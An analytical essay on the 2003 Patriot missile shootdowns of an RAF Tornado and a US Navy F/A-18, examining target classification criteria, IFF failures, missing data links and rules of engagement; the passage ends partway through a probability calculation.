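# Missing anomaly signals in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18

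## The Patriot system, its crews and the two shootdowns in outline

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army has used since the early 1980s. Its crews fire guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, and its computers handle most of the steps between the first radar return and the launch. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The military calls an attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

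None of the crews meant to fire at an aircraft. The Tornado appeared on the first crew's screen as a radar-homing missile. Eleven days later, other crews believed a ballistic missile was heading towards them, and the missiles they launched hit the F/A-18. In both cases there were anomaly signals, which are observable signs that a system is outside its validated conditions (the targets, surroundings and equipment states in which testers have shown that it works) or that its conclusion may be mistaken. As far as the public record shows, nobody had tied any of these signals to a halt condition, a rule that stops or suspends an engagement when a specified anomaly signal appears.

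### A battery and its crew

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, can fight alone or under a battalion. It has one radar, one engagement control station and up to eight launchers, plus a truck with generators and a mast for the radio antennas. The radar's flat antenna stays still while electronics steer the beam, so one radar can search the sky, track many objects, interrogate aircraft to identify them and guide missiles in flight. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the engagement control station is the battery's only manned post during a battle, so the crew learns what is in the sky only through two consoles and the radio links.

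The station is a shelter on the back of a truck. The tactical control officer sits at one console and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, at the other. A third soldier handles communications. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) described the two console jobs from inside a station in Kuwait, where he was a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion. The assistant uses a joystick to "hook" a symbol on the screen, the crew's first step in finding out whether the object is friendly.

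According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a reference manual, each launcher carries four of the older PAC-2 (Patriot Advanced Capability-2) missiles or sixteen of the newer PAC-3 missiles. The crew can set a launcher to "operate" or "standby" from the station, and a launcher on standby does not fire.

A battalion normally has six batteries. Its headquarters van, the Information and Coordination Central, closely resembles a battery's control station, but its crew, which includes the tactical director and an assistant, directs batteries instead of launchers. The battalion's computer combines the tracks that the batteries send up, resolves conflicts between their identifications and can pass engagement commands down. It also selects targets and chooses which battery should fire at them, though the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) restricts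 that last function to targets other than ballistic missiles. A brigade and the Air Force's control centres are above the battalion. In 2003 an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units.

A battery can lose contact with all of these people. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual describes three modes of operation: control over a data link, "independent" operation with voice contact only, and "autonomous" operation with no contact with higher authority. "Autonomous" here refers to the chain of command, not to how much the computer does. British investigators called the battery that shot down the Tornado autonomous, but it still had a radio relay through a neighbouring unit, so in the manual's terms it was closer to independent.

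### From radar return to intercept

The computer uses successive radar returns to build a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. The crew sees the track as a symbol on the screen. The difference between a track and an object mattered in April 2003 because a false track, one that matches no real object of that kind, can have the same symbol as a true one.

In the next step, classification, the system decides what kind of object the track is. Identification is the decision about whether the object is friendly, hostile or unknown. The 1987 manual further divides friends into friends, true friends, assumed friends and special friends. Although classification and identification are formally separate steps, they depended on each other in practice, because the Patriot computer counted the lack of a friendly reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

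The two classifications at issue in 2003 were tactical ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. A tactical ballistic missile, such as the Scud, burns its rocket only at the start of its flight and then follows a mostly unpowered arc to its target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. A Patriot radar has to transmit to work, so it is a natural target, and a crew that sees an anti-radiation missile coming has reason to think its own battery is about to be hit.

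Identification relies heavily on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. IFF has five modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft over Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

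Whether the crew may then fire depends on its orders. Rules of engagement state when a unit may fire, including in self-defence, and the crew also sets a weapons control status on the console. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order.

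When the computer sends the launch command, the radar detects the missile and steers it towards the target. As a PAC-2 nears the target, it receives radar energy reflected from the target and relays it to the ground, where the computer calculates the final corrections. The warhead then explodes close to the target. A PAC-3 uses its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. The crew can use override buttons to intervene, even after launch. "Engage hold" prevents automatic launches against a chosen target. "Cease fire" stops the engagement but does not affect missiles already in the air, while "hold fire" also orders those missiles to destroy themselves.

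### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless a person stops it. The two modes share much of their equipment and procedure, and the operators can overrule the computer in either. But if the crew is unsure and does nothing, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who had by then worked with Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. He argued that the approach suited Safeguard because the tolerance for mistakes is very high in a nuclear war, but suited Patriot much less because it works at lower altitudes among ambiguous traffic. When the Army first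 fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. But engaging a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for people to do by hand, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

### What Patriot was in Iraq to do

The Army originally bought Patriot to shoot down aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in 2003 was to defend against tactical ballistic missiles and to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft.

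Patriot had no role against aircraft, but this restriction could protect an aircraft only if the system classified it as one. The system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a ballistic missile track appeared near the F/A-18, so each engagement fell under one of Patriot's two permitted tasks.

Friendly flights, which Patriot crews could mistake for threats, far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* both give about 41,000 coalition sorties. The Board compared these with nine Iraqi missiles and put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at about 4,000 to 1. The two sources differ on the number of fire units. The Board counted up to 40 American units and 22 from four coalition nations, while the Army document lists 41 and 13. Neither explains the difference.

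### The two losses

The Tornado, a GR4A with the serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 2348 on 22 March, by the clock used in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), or 0248 on 23 March local time. The two men on board, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) named as Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The battery's crew had fired in self-defence at what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. (The three hours between the two clocks are the difference between Greenwich and Kuwaiti time, which is why some accounts date the loss a day later.)

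The F/A-18 was one of two returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk on 2 April when Patriot missiles struck it near Karbala, in central Iraq. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The crews of two batteries and the battalion's command post had all mistaken what they saw for an Iraqi ballistic missile; Hawley attributes the engagement to a false track. Sources also differ on the date of this shootdown. The Aviation Safety Network's user-written entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which would still be 2 April in Greenwich Mean Time.

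According to MIT Technology Review, a PAC-2 missile destroyed the Tornado and two PAC-3 missiles destroyed the F/A-18, so a fault in one type of interceptor cannot explain both shootdowns.

### Eleven engagements or twelve

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) were fratricides. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who operate it. Because of the fratricide rate, the general in command at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked for the study of human performance that Hawley's team carried out in 2004.

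CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* gives a total of twelve engagements rather than eleven, "three of them with our own planes". The extra one occurred on 25 March, when a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. In no account did the battery launch anything at the F-16. The Defense Science Board also lists three fratricide incidents, which is correct because American forces fired on American forces in the F-16 incident. The two totals are consistent, since eleven is the number of times US Patriot crews engaged something and twelve adds the attack on a Patriot battery. A count of volleys would differ from both. One briefing to the Board was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", with no definition of a volley.

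The 18 per cent figure rests on only eleven engagements. One fratricide fewer would have made it 10 per cent, and one more would have made it 25. Measured against sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board used this second measure to argue that, with so many flights and about 60 fire units, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur somewhere. That is a fair point about the risk to any one pilot, but it is much less reassuring to a crew that sees a hostile missile symbol on its screen and must decide whether to fire. That crew needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and 18 per cent may well be too low, because it leaves out the false missiles at which nobody fired.

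### The evidence, and what is still closed

No full investigation report on either shootdown is public. The best document is a six-page summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence issued in May 2004. The Board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The summary lists contributory factors, including several on the British side, which is some reason to trust it. But it covers only the UK Board's conclusions and five of its twelve recommendations.

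The American counterpart is less detailed. US Central Command, which ran the war, published a short release on the Tornado in the same month. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and investigators found no negligence. The F/A-18 summary did not appear until December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported its main finding, that three groups of operators had reinforced one another's mistake, and noted that the summary did not explain how they came to make it.

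The Defense Science Board's complete report is classified. The public summary has about three pages of findings, mostly on Patriot's performance in general. The Board conceded that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Its list of briefings includes investigations by the Army Inspector General and the Air Force, work by the Center for Naval Analyses, and an additional assessment of the F/A-18 incident, but the summary gives little more than their titles and speakers.

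The Army's own board of inquiry is also classified, and outsiders know of it chiefly through Hawley. He read its documents in 2004 and quotes phrases from them, including a complaint that Patriot training consisted of "rote drills". Nobody without a clearance can check those quotations against their context. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 on the human problems of automated air defence, and he regards the events of 2003 as having confirmed it. None of this makes him unreliable, and he supplies some details that the official releases omit. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action, while Hawley reports that the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. These accounts could both be true if somebody higher up declined the recommendation, but the public record does not show whether that happened.

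The exact criteria Patriot's software used to recognise an anti-radiation missile and the full text of the self-defence rules are also classified. Declassification would fill those gaps, but it might reveal less about the F/A-18 shootdown. Riggs, who had left the battery before that night and relied on unnamed Army sources for what happened, reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

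## How the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile

The public record is fuller for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The Tornado, the second of a pair, had finished its mission over Iraq and crossed back into Kuwaiti airspace, where its crew ran through their checks. It then began descending towards Ali Al Salem, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Ministry of Defence reported that the jet's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the descent began. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and launched. Their missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet.

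The pilot flew at the published speed and height for a return to the base, and the battery's crew followed their rules of engagement. Apart from the transponder's failure to respond, much of the explanation must therefore lie in the classification criteria and the rules of engagement.

### Classification by preset bounds

The RAF Board of Inquiry gave only an outline of the method. It said Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the aircraft is flying in a pair, but gives no source. The actual limits used to classify a target are not public.

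The simplest rule of this kind sets a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. The computer gives a track the label if all its measurements fall within those limits. Problems arise when one set of limits has to cover several missiles that fly differently. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and are not based on Patriot's real settings.

| | Speed (mph) | Angle of descent |
|---|---|---|
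| Missile A | 500–700 | 20–40° |
| Missile B | 1,500–2,300 | 5–15° |
| One rule covering both | 500–2,300 | 5–40° |
| Descending jet | 550 | 6° |

The jet fits neither missile, since it descends too gently for A and flies too slowly for B. It still falls within the combined rule's limits, and if it is also heading for the radar and not responding to IFF, the system classifies it as a missile. About four-fifths of the combinations the rule allows fit neither missile. Adding another missile type can widen these limits but never narrow them.

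Separate limits for each missile would close those gaps, but would not help if one of the missiles actually flew like a jet. Whether Patriot's software used combined or separate limits is not public.

### Criteria for the whole world

The Board found that Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq", and counted them as a contributory factor. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, also named the wide criteria as a factor.

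The criteria were broad because the Army stations Patriot units all over the world, so the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics, as McCarthy (2013) pointed out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis on the Tornado shootdown. Criteria that are too narrow also put people at risk, because a missile that falls outside them may reach the radar. McCarthy recommended criteria that are neither too broad nor too narrow, which is sensible but doesn't settle where the limits should be.

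McCarthy also wrote that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, through the tabular displays on their consoles, if the battalion had told them what to enter. The battalion could have passed the instruction by voice through the neighbouring battery. McCarthy cites no document for this. If this is right, correcting the criteria before the shootdown only required somebody to work out the Iraqi values and read them over the radio, without any new software.

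The US Army's 1997 battalion manual already stressed the importance of defining the basic characteristics of the primary air threat in each theatre, and made the battalion's intelligence officer responsible for keeping up with that threat. Its threat chapter has sections on drones, helicopters, ballistic and cruise missiles, and aircraft, but none on anti-radiation missiles. A later US Army manual, *ATP 3-01.16*, has a separate anti-radiation missile template in its chapter on evaluating the threat.

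### The known Iraqi threat

Iraq had anti-radiation missiles, or had once had them. In *Iraq's Missing Air Force and Army Aviation*, a note from the second week of the war, Cordesman (2003) listed the AS-37, the radar-homing version of the subsonic Anglo-French Martel missile, among the air-to-surface missiles that Iraq retained. The list also includes an "AS-11", which could be either a Soviet anti-radiation missile or an old French anti-tank missile with the same designation.

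Iraq used the ARMAT, the Martel's French successor, against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1991 American forces captured what they believed to be a Soviet Kh-28. The number of these weapons that still worked in 2003 is not publicly known. Cordesman mentioned estimates that Iraq had kept less than half of its air munitions after the 1991 war.

These missiles complicate the Board's criticism. A Kh-28 can reach three times the speed of sound, or roughly 2,100 mph at 20,000 feet, which is too fast to be mistaken for a Tornado on its way in to land. But an ARMAT only becomes supersonic in a dive. Otherwise it flies at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound, roughly 640 mph at the same height, which a fast jet can also reach.

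A Patriot crew probably also had more reason to fear the ARMAT than the Kh-28, because the ARMAT had interchangeable seekers for a wide band of radar frequencies, while the original Kh-28 seeker could home on only two older Western systems. Criteria tailored to Iraq's missiles would therefore have been narrower, but if they had covered the ARMAT, the Tornado might still have met them. The Board presumably knew more about the actual limits than it published in its summary, but it did not claim there that tighter criteria would have excluded the Tornado.

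A much better reason to doubt the symbol was that all of these missiles need an aircraft to launch them. Haulman, a US Air Force historian, found in *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (2015) that the Iraqi Air Force flew no sorties against the 2003 invasion. On one of the estimates Cordesman reproduced, Iraq had only about 30 serviceable aircraft of the two main types that could carry an ARMAT or a Kh-28. Their pilots would have had to fly through airspace full of coalition aircraft to within about 75 miles of the battery, the longest range given for either missile.

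The battery's crew could not have known in the first days of the war that Iraqi pilots would never take off. Nine days later, Cordesman still mentioned a last round of near-suicidal attacks as a possibility, while calling it pure speculation. But the crew just needed to know whether any Iraqi aircraft was in the air that night, and only people with a wider view of the airspace could have told them.

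According to The Times, the Iraqis fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. Every symbol that indicated an Iraqi anti-radiation missile to a Patriot crew was therefore false, even if the track fitted the criteria well.

### Cues in the flight path

The Board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The label was therefore provisional, and the computer kept testing the track after the symbol appeared. The Board did not explain which change would have removed the label. The likely reason is that a jet on its way to a runway eventually turns, slows down or levels off, while an anti-radiation missile has to keep heading for the radar, so their paths may look alike only for a while. How long the crew would have had to wait is not public, and waiting was dangerous if, as they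 believed, a missile was on its way.

It is also unclear how much the descent looked like a missile's. McCarthy called it a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until just before the approach and then dives for the runway. The Board wrote only that the pilot had just begun a descent.

If the jet started down from 23,000 feet, it had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile hit it. The Cove puts three minutes between classification and impact. If the classification came at the start of the descent, the jet was losing about 1,700 feet a minute, an ordinary rate for an aircraft. If the descent took one minute, the rate was about 5,000 feet a minute, which fits McCarthy's description better.

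The Tornado's distance and speed would help explain the classification, but the only published figures are doubtful. The Times reported that the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile struck. Covering 16 miles in a minute requires 960 mph, about a third faster than sound at that height, and a pilot flying the published return speed is unlikely to have been supersonic. At a more ordinary 480 mph, the distance would take two minutes. According to the Board, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, so the newspaper or the official who briefed it may have combined that minute with the aircraft's distance at a different moment.

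The sources also disagree about where the battery was. The Times placed it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq, while McCarthy placed it near Camp Doha, the land commander's headquarters. Without knowing its position, nobody outside the inquiries can say how closely the jet's path pointed at the radar. A straight line to the radar from 17,938 feet up and 16 miles away would slope down at about 12 degrees, but no published source gives the angle of the Tornado's path.

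Two other cues did not depend on the geometry. The first was that the Tornado was flying a published profile. Coalition planners had set the speed and height for returning aircraft in advance, and Patriot's computers already held the missile criteria. Anyone with access to both could have checked, without a test flight, whether an aircraft following the procedure would meet the criteria, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

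Any other aircraft that followed the same procedure past the same battery with a failed transponder would also have risked being classified as an anti-radiation missile. Flight International (2004) reported that the Ministry of Defence called the circumstances of the shootdown "unique", but this may be true only of the combination of failures.

The other cue was the second aircraft. An Iraqi anti-radiation missile was unlikely to arrive in formation with an RAF jet, and according to The Cove the other Tornado's IFF was working. A friendly aircraft close by on the same route would have been a good reason to recheck the track with no IFF response. However, the distance between the two jets is not public, and neither is what the crew's screen showed of the first one. If Patriot did take flying in a pair into account, as The Cove reports, it still classified the Tornado as a missile.

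### A symbol with no room for doubt

The U.S. Army's reference manual allows "unknown" as an identity, so the crew can see when it has not been determined whose object it is. No public description of Patriot includes a similar way to show doubt about what kind of object it is, such as a probability or a mark for a track that barely met the criteria. As far as public sources show, a jet that barely met the missile criteria had the same symbol as a real missile that met them easily.

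A display could have shown how close the track was to the limits, how long it had been inside them, or whether it fitted an aircraft equally well. The last would probably have been the most useful. But a single confidence figure would have been only as reliable as its assumptions, most importantly about how common real missiles were.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 silent tracks descending towards a battery is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Suppose the rule labels 95 per cent of missiles correctly and 5 per cent of jets wrongly. Out of 1,000 tracks, it will give the missile symbol to about 50 jets and probably to the one real missile, so each missile symbol has about a 2 per cent chance of being right. If one track in ten is a missile, that chance rises to about 68 per cent.

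A crew cannot tell from the flight path alone which of these situations it is in, because that depends on whether the enemy is flying and how many friendly aircraft have broken transponders. A confidence figure based only on the flight path might well have been high for the Tornado, which would have made the crew more certain of the wrong classification.

### From label to permission to fire

The battery's primary role was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but its rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. The crew had a track that met all the criteria for one, and in practice this classification made the track a threat they were permitted to fire on.

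The crew made one further check, an IFF interrogation. The lack of a reply must have seemed like confirmation to them, but it added very little because the transponder's failure to reply had already counted towards the classification. A check on something the classification had not used, such as a call to someone who knew which aircraft were due back, would have been more informative.

The Cove reports that the battery was under "weapons tight" and argues that the order was too permissive for a unit with so little outside information. But a stricter order would probably not have saved the Tornado, because even "weapons hold" lets a crew fire in self-defence, which was this crew's reason for firing.

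The Board concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then shot down. This seems odd at first, because the software classified the aircraft and the rules governed only what followed. The full text of the rules might explain it, perhaps because they also set out what a crew had to confirm before accepting the classification. Caplin limited the point to friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. For those aircraft, the rules added no effective protection beyond the classification itself.

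US Central Command's finding that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" is consistent with this. The crew believed they were under attack, which was enough to justify firing under the rules. The American Forces Press Service reported that nobody was charged or disciplined, which seems fair, since the crew did what their orders allowed.

The two countries differed, however, in how much they blamed the transponder. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to its failure. The British Board agreed that a reply in Mode 4 would have prevented the classification, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. The British list is more convincing, because a transponder can fail on any flight, and what happened after this one failed depended on Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement.

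## Identification without a reply, without codes and without an outside picture

The Patriot crew interrogated the Tornado before firing and got no reply. IFF modes can operate alone or together, so a working transponder might have replied in several modes at once.

A correct reply in Mode 4 is stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than one in Mode 1. Mode 1 is unencrypted, so an enemy who overheard a code could in principle copy it, and a battery can recognise the code only if somebody has loaded the current list. In Mode 4 the aircraft and the battery need the same secret key. An aircraft without the key can give the right reply only by luck, so a correct reply comes close to proving that the aircraft is friendly.

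The crew sees the same thing on the screen whether there is no reply because the target is an enemy missile, because a friendly jet has a failed transponder or the wrong codes, or because the Patriot battery's own interrogator is broken and gets no replies from anyone.

Separating these causes for the Tornado took an inquiry. According to the Ministry of Defence, the battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement. The RAF Board also ruled out external damage to the aircraft's IFF and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, by accident or on purpose. The remaining explanation was a fault in the Tornado's own equipment.

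The battery's crew could have checked little of this in the minute they had. Mode 4 replies from other aircraft would have shown them that the interrogator was working. But that would have made the Tornado look more suspicious, because it would have ruled out one innocent explanation for its failure to reply.

### A fault the aircrew could not see

The Tornado's ground crew tested its IFF before engine start and found it working, but under the procedures of the time they tested only Mode 4. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate points in the flight, including after the return to Kuwaiti airspace, but a correctly set switch does not show that the transponder is transmitting.

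The investigators found that certain power failures in the IFF might trigger no cockpit warning. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation for the missing IFF reply, but did not claim to have proved it. As far as the two airmen could tell, their transponder was working.

An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier, a British short-range air defence missile, had a chance to catch the fault just after take-off because it regularly interrogated aircraft leaving the base. It did not report the Tornado or log a fault. The RAF Board also found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any interrogation during the mission. A recorded reply to the Rapier unit would have been such evidence, so the lack of a fault report does not establish a second successful test. McCarthy suggested that the unit might have failed to interrogate the jet, missed the lack of a reply or had a fault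 of its own. The public record does not rule out any of these.

Nobody outside the inquiries knows when the transponder failed. If it failed late, the investigators found no evidence of its earlier replies that they considered firm. If it failed near take-off, the Tornado flew to Iraq and back without replying to anyone, and several people may have had the chance to notice and tell its crew. McCarthy pointed out that controllers commonly interrogate aircraft entering the airspace they manage, and that neither of the two public reports mentions anyone doing this for the Tornado.

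The coalition had procedures for an aircraft that had lost its IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the loss. The RAF Board found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading and counted this as a separate contributory factor, but it did not publish the wording. Clearer instructions would not have helped this crew unless they knew their transponder had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later asked for both a cockpit warning in every failure mode and a check by interrogation after take-off.

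### The codes that were not in the battery

The battery had its own identification problem, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into its equipment. The RAF Board thought the missing voice and data connections to battalion headquarters might have made the codes harder to get. The Board's reference to the battery's "difficulty" in receiving them suggests the crew knew they were missing. McCarthy wrote that the battalion normally sends such information over the data link, and that without the link the crew would have had to find the codes elsewhere and type them in.

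The RAF Board concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the Tornado's failure to reply if a power failure shut down the whole transponder, because the jet then could not have replied in Mode 1 even with the codes loaded. The codes could have saved the aircraft only if the fault disabled Mode 4 and left Mode 1 working. The summary refers to "certain power failures associated with the IFF", which could mean a total or a partial failure.

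The Mode 1 codes mattered more clearly for other aircraft. A friendly jet with a fault confined to Mode 4 could identify itself to any battery that held those codes, but not to this one. McCarthy noted that two modes can also give conflicting results, such as a correct reply in Mode 1 and none in Mode 4. That would puzzle a crew, but it would give them a reason to doubt that they were looking at a missile.

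### Mode 4's known record

Without Mode 1, the battery could recognise friendly aircraft electronically only through Mode 4. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. The Board considered this hardly surprising, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, and was puzzled that a lasting fix had never received enough support.

The public summary gives no failure rate and doesn't divide the failures among transponders, interrogators and keys, so it cannot show whether the Tornado's fault was typical. The panel did look at the subject in some detail, and on one day of its February 2004 meetings it heard briefings on the security of Mode 4 and on the development of its successor, Mode 5.

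The Army had reached a similar view within months of the war. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a briefing from the Army's lessons-learned centre said electronic means of identifying objects in the air had shown "low reliability". The problems it listed included jammed communications, transponders that could not communicate with air defence crews, and "atrophied" skills.

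Phil Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department, said one reason the problem had not been fixed was that IFF did not get the attention that large, visible weapons programmes received. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reproduced his remarks from the trade publication Inside Defense.

Mode 4's poor record made a missing reply weaker evidence that a track was hostile, because the more often transponders and interrogators fail, the more friendly aircraft give no reply. The people who had watched Mode 4 fail in exercises therefore had information that a Patriot crew needed when deciding whether to fire. There is no public sign that anyone turned it into guidance on how to treat a silent track.

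### A relay through another battery

Patriot batteries normally fight as part of a battalion and receive information from others over data links and voice radio. Most of this information concerns the identity and proximity of airborne objects, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual. It lets a battery recognise friendly aircraft that its own equipment has not identified.

The battery that fired on the Tornado had no such link because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. No public source explains the delay. The U.S. Army's manual had said that a battalion would probably travel partly by air and partly by sea, and had advised units to send at least one soldier with all equipment so that essential parts would not get lost.

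McCarthy argued that the relay was too slow to help. The crew would have had about a minute to call the neighbouring battery, have it pass the question to the battalion, and get the answer back. McCarthy gives no measured times, but the volume of air traffic supports the point. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or nearly one a minute across the theatre. Nobody could have kept a battery up to date on that much traffic by reading it out over a relay.

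A data link might have shown the Patriot crew the Tornado's earlier flight path. Someone who had tracked the jet out of Iraq would have had good reason to think it was friendly, whether or not its transponder worked. This is probably what the RAF Board meant when it wrote that a better view of the wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft "without a working IFF".

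But that argument assumes that somebody had the right information and that the link would have attached it to the right track. The F/A-18 shootdown gives reason to doubt the second assumption. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, an American E-3 radar aircraft tracked both Navy jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks with those from the E-3.

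Matching tracks in this way is called correlation. Two radars detect the same aircraft from different places and at slightly different moments, and small errors in the radars' positions or alignment can make one aircraft look like two. The U.S. Army warned in its manual that crews could not manage the air battle accurately unless Patriot and Hawk, an older air defence missile system, were precisely aligned with each other. If correlation fails, the track a crew is about to fire at can lack a friendly label even though the correct label is available on the network.

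The Defense Science Board treated this as a general weakness of American air defence. Patriot, the E-3 and the Navy's ship-based Aegis system lacked the communication links, the means of correlating tracks and the overall design needed to share what they detected. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Rules may also have been an obstacle. One briefing to the panel covered a ban on moving data into and out of the theatre and limits in Defense Department regulations on correlating tracks.

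The data link would have improved the Tornado's chances of being correctly identified, but it is uncertain by how much. The RAF Board did not estimate the improvement, and it was describing what a crew would have done with an outside picture, which the coalition's systems often failed to deliver.

### A return route within range of the missiles

An aircraft's location at a given time can help identify it even if its radio equipment has failed. The U.S. Army's manual distinguishes between positive control, in which controllers identify aircraft and direct fire over data or voice links, and procedural control, which relies on measures arranged beforehand. The right mix depends partly on how well electronic identification works. According to Government Executive, the Army's lessons-learned briefing urged the use of procedural methods because electronic ones were unreliable.

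The Tornado was following a published procedure that brought it within reach of the Patriot missiles. The RAF Board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the procedures had considered where the batteries were and the likely arcs of their missiles. The air and land headquarters each had liaison staff at the other, and there were more at the local US Air Force control centre, but the Board still found a "breakdown in planning and communication".

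The Navy jets had no protected return corridors either. CNA listed the decision not to set them up as one of the points where people could have reduced the risk to the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as well as repairs to Mode 4.

Keeping every aircraft out of range would have been difficult. McCarthy accepted that friendly aircraft have to fly near missile batteries if both are to do their jobs. The U.S. Army's manual recommended that batteries defending against ballistic missiles should normally stand no more than 20 kilometres from what they protect, so an air base defended this way can hardly have a landing route outside Patriot's range.

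A corridor through the batteries' range can still work if crews know where it is and their orders restrict fire inside it. The battery without a data link would have needed the details in advance, by hand or over the relay. The restriction would also have had to cover tracks that Patriot had classified as missiles. Otherwise a crew could still have fired in self-defence at a track it knew was inside a corridor for friendly aircraft.

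Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), in a paper for a symposium on military operational research, used the RAF Board's findings to argue for "identification in depth", a series of measures that would withstand technical failure and human error. The aim is sensible, but whether the measures fail independently matters more than how many there are. On the Tornado, one power failure probably disabled Mode 4 and perhaps Mode 1, and because it gave no warning, the lost-IFF procedures were useless too. One late shipment left the battery without its data link and may also have kept it from getting the Mode 1 codes. A protected route would have depended much less on the transponder, so its absence is the most regrettable gap in the planning.

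### How much silence should have counted

The Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile is rounded down from about 4,600 to 1, based on 41,000 sorties and nine missile engagements.

Suppose that one friendly sortie in 1,000 flies with a silent transponder. This rate is invented, since no real one is public. The silent tracks would then be 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles, which never reply. A missing reply is strong evidence of a missile, because it reduces the ratio from thousands of friends per missile to fewer than five. But a silent track is still much more likely to be a friend than a missile.

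The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight path. Let *m* be the share of missiles that the flight-profile test labels as missiles, and *f* the share of silent friends that it wrongly labels as missiles. The odds that a labelled track really is a missile are:

(9 × *m*) ÷ (41 × *f*)

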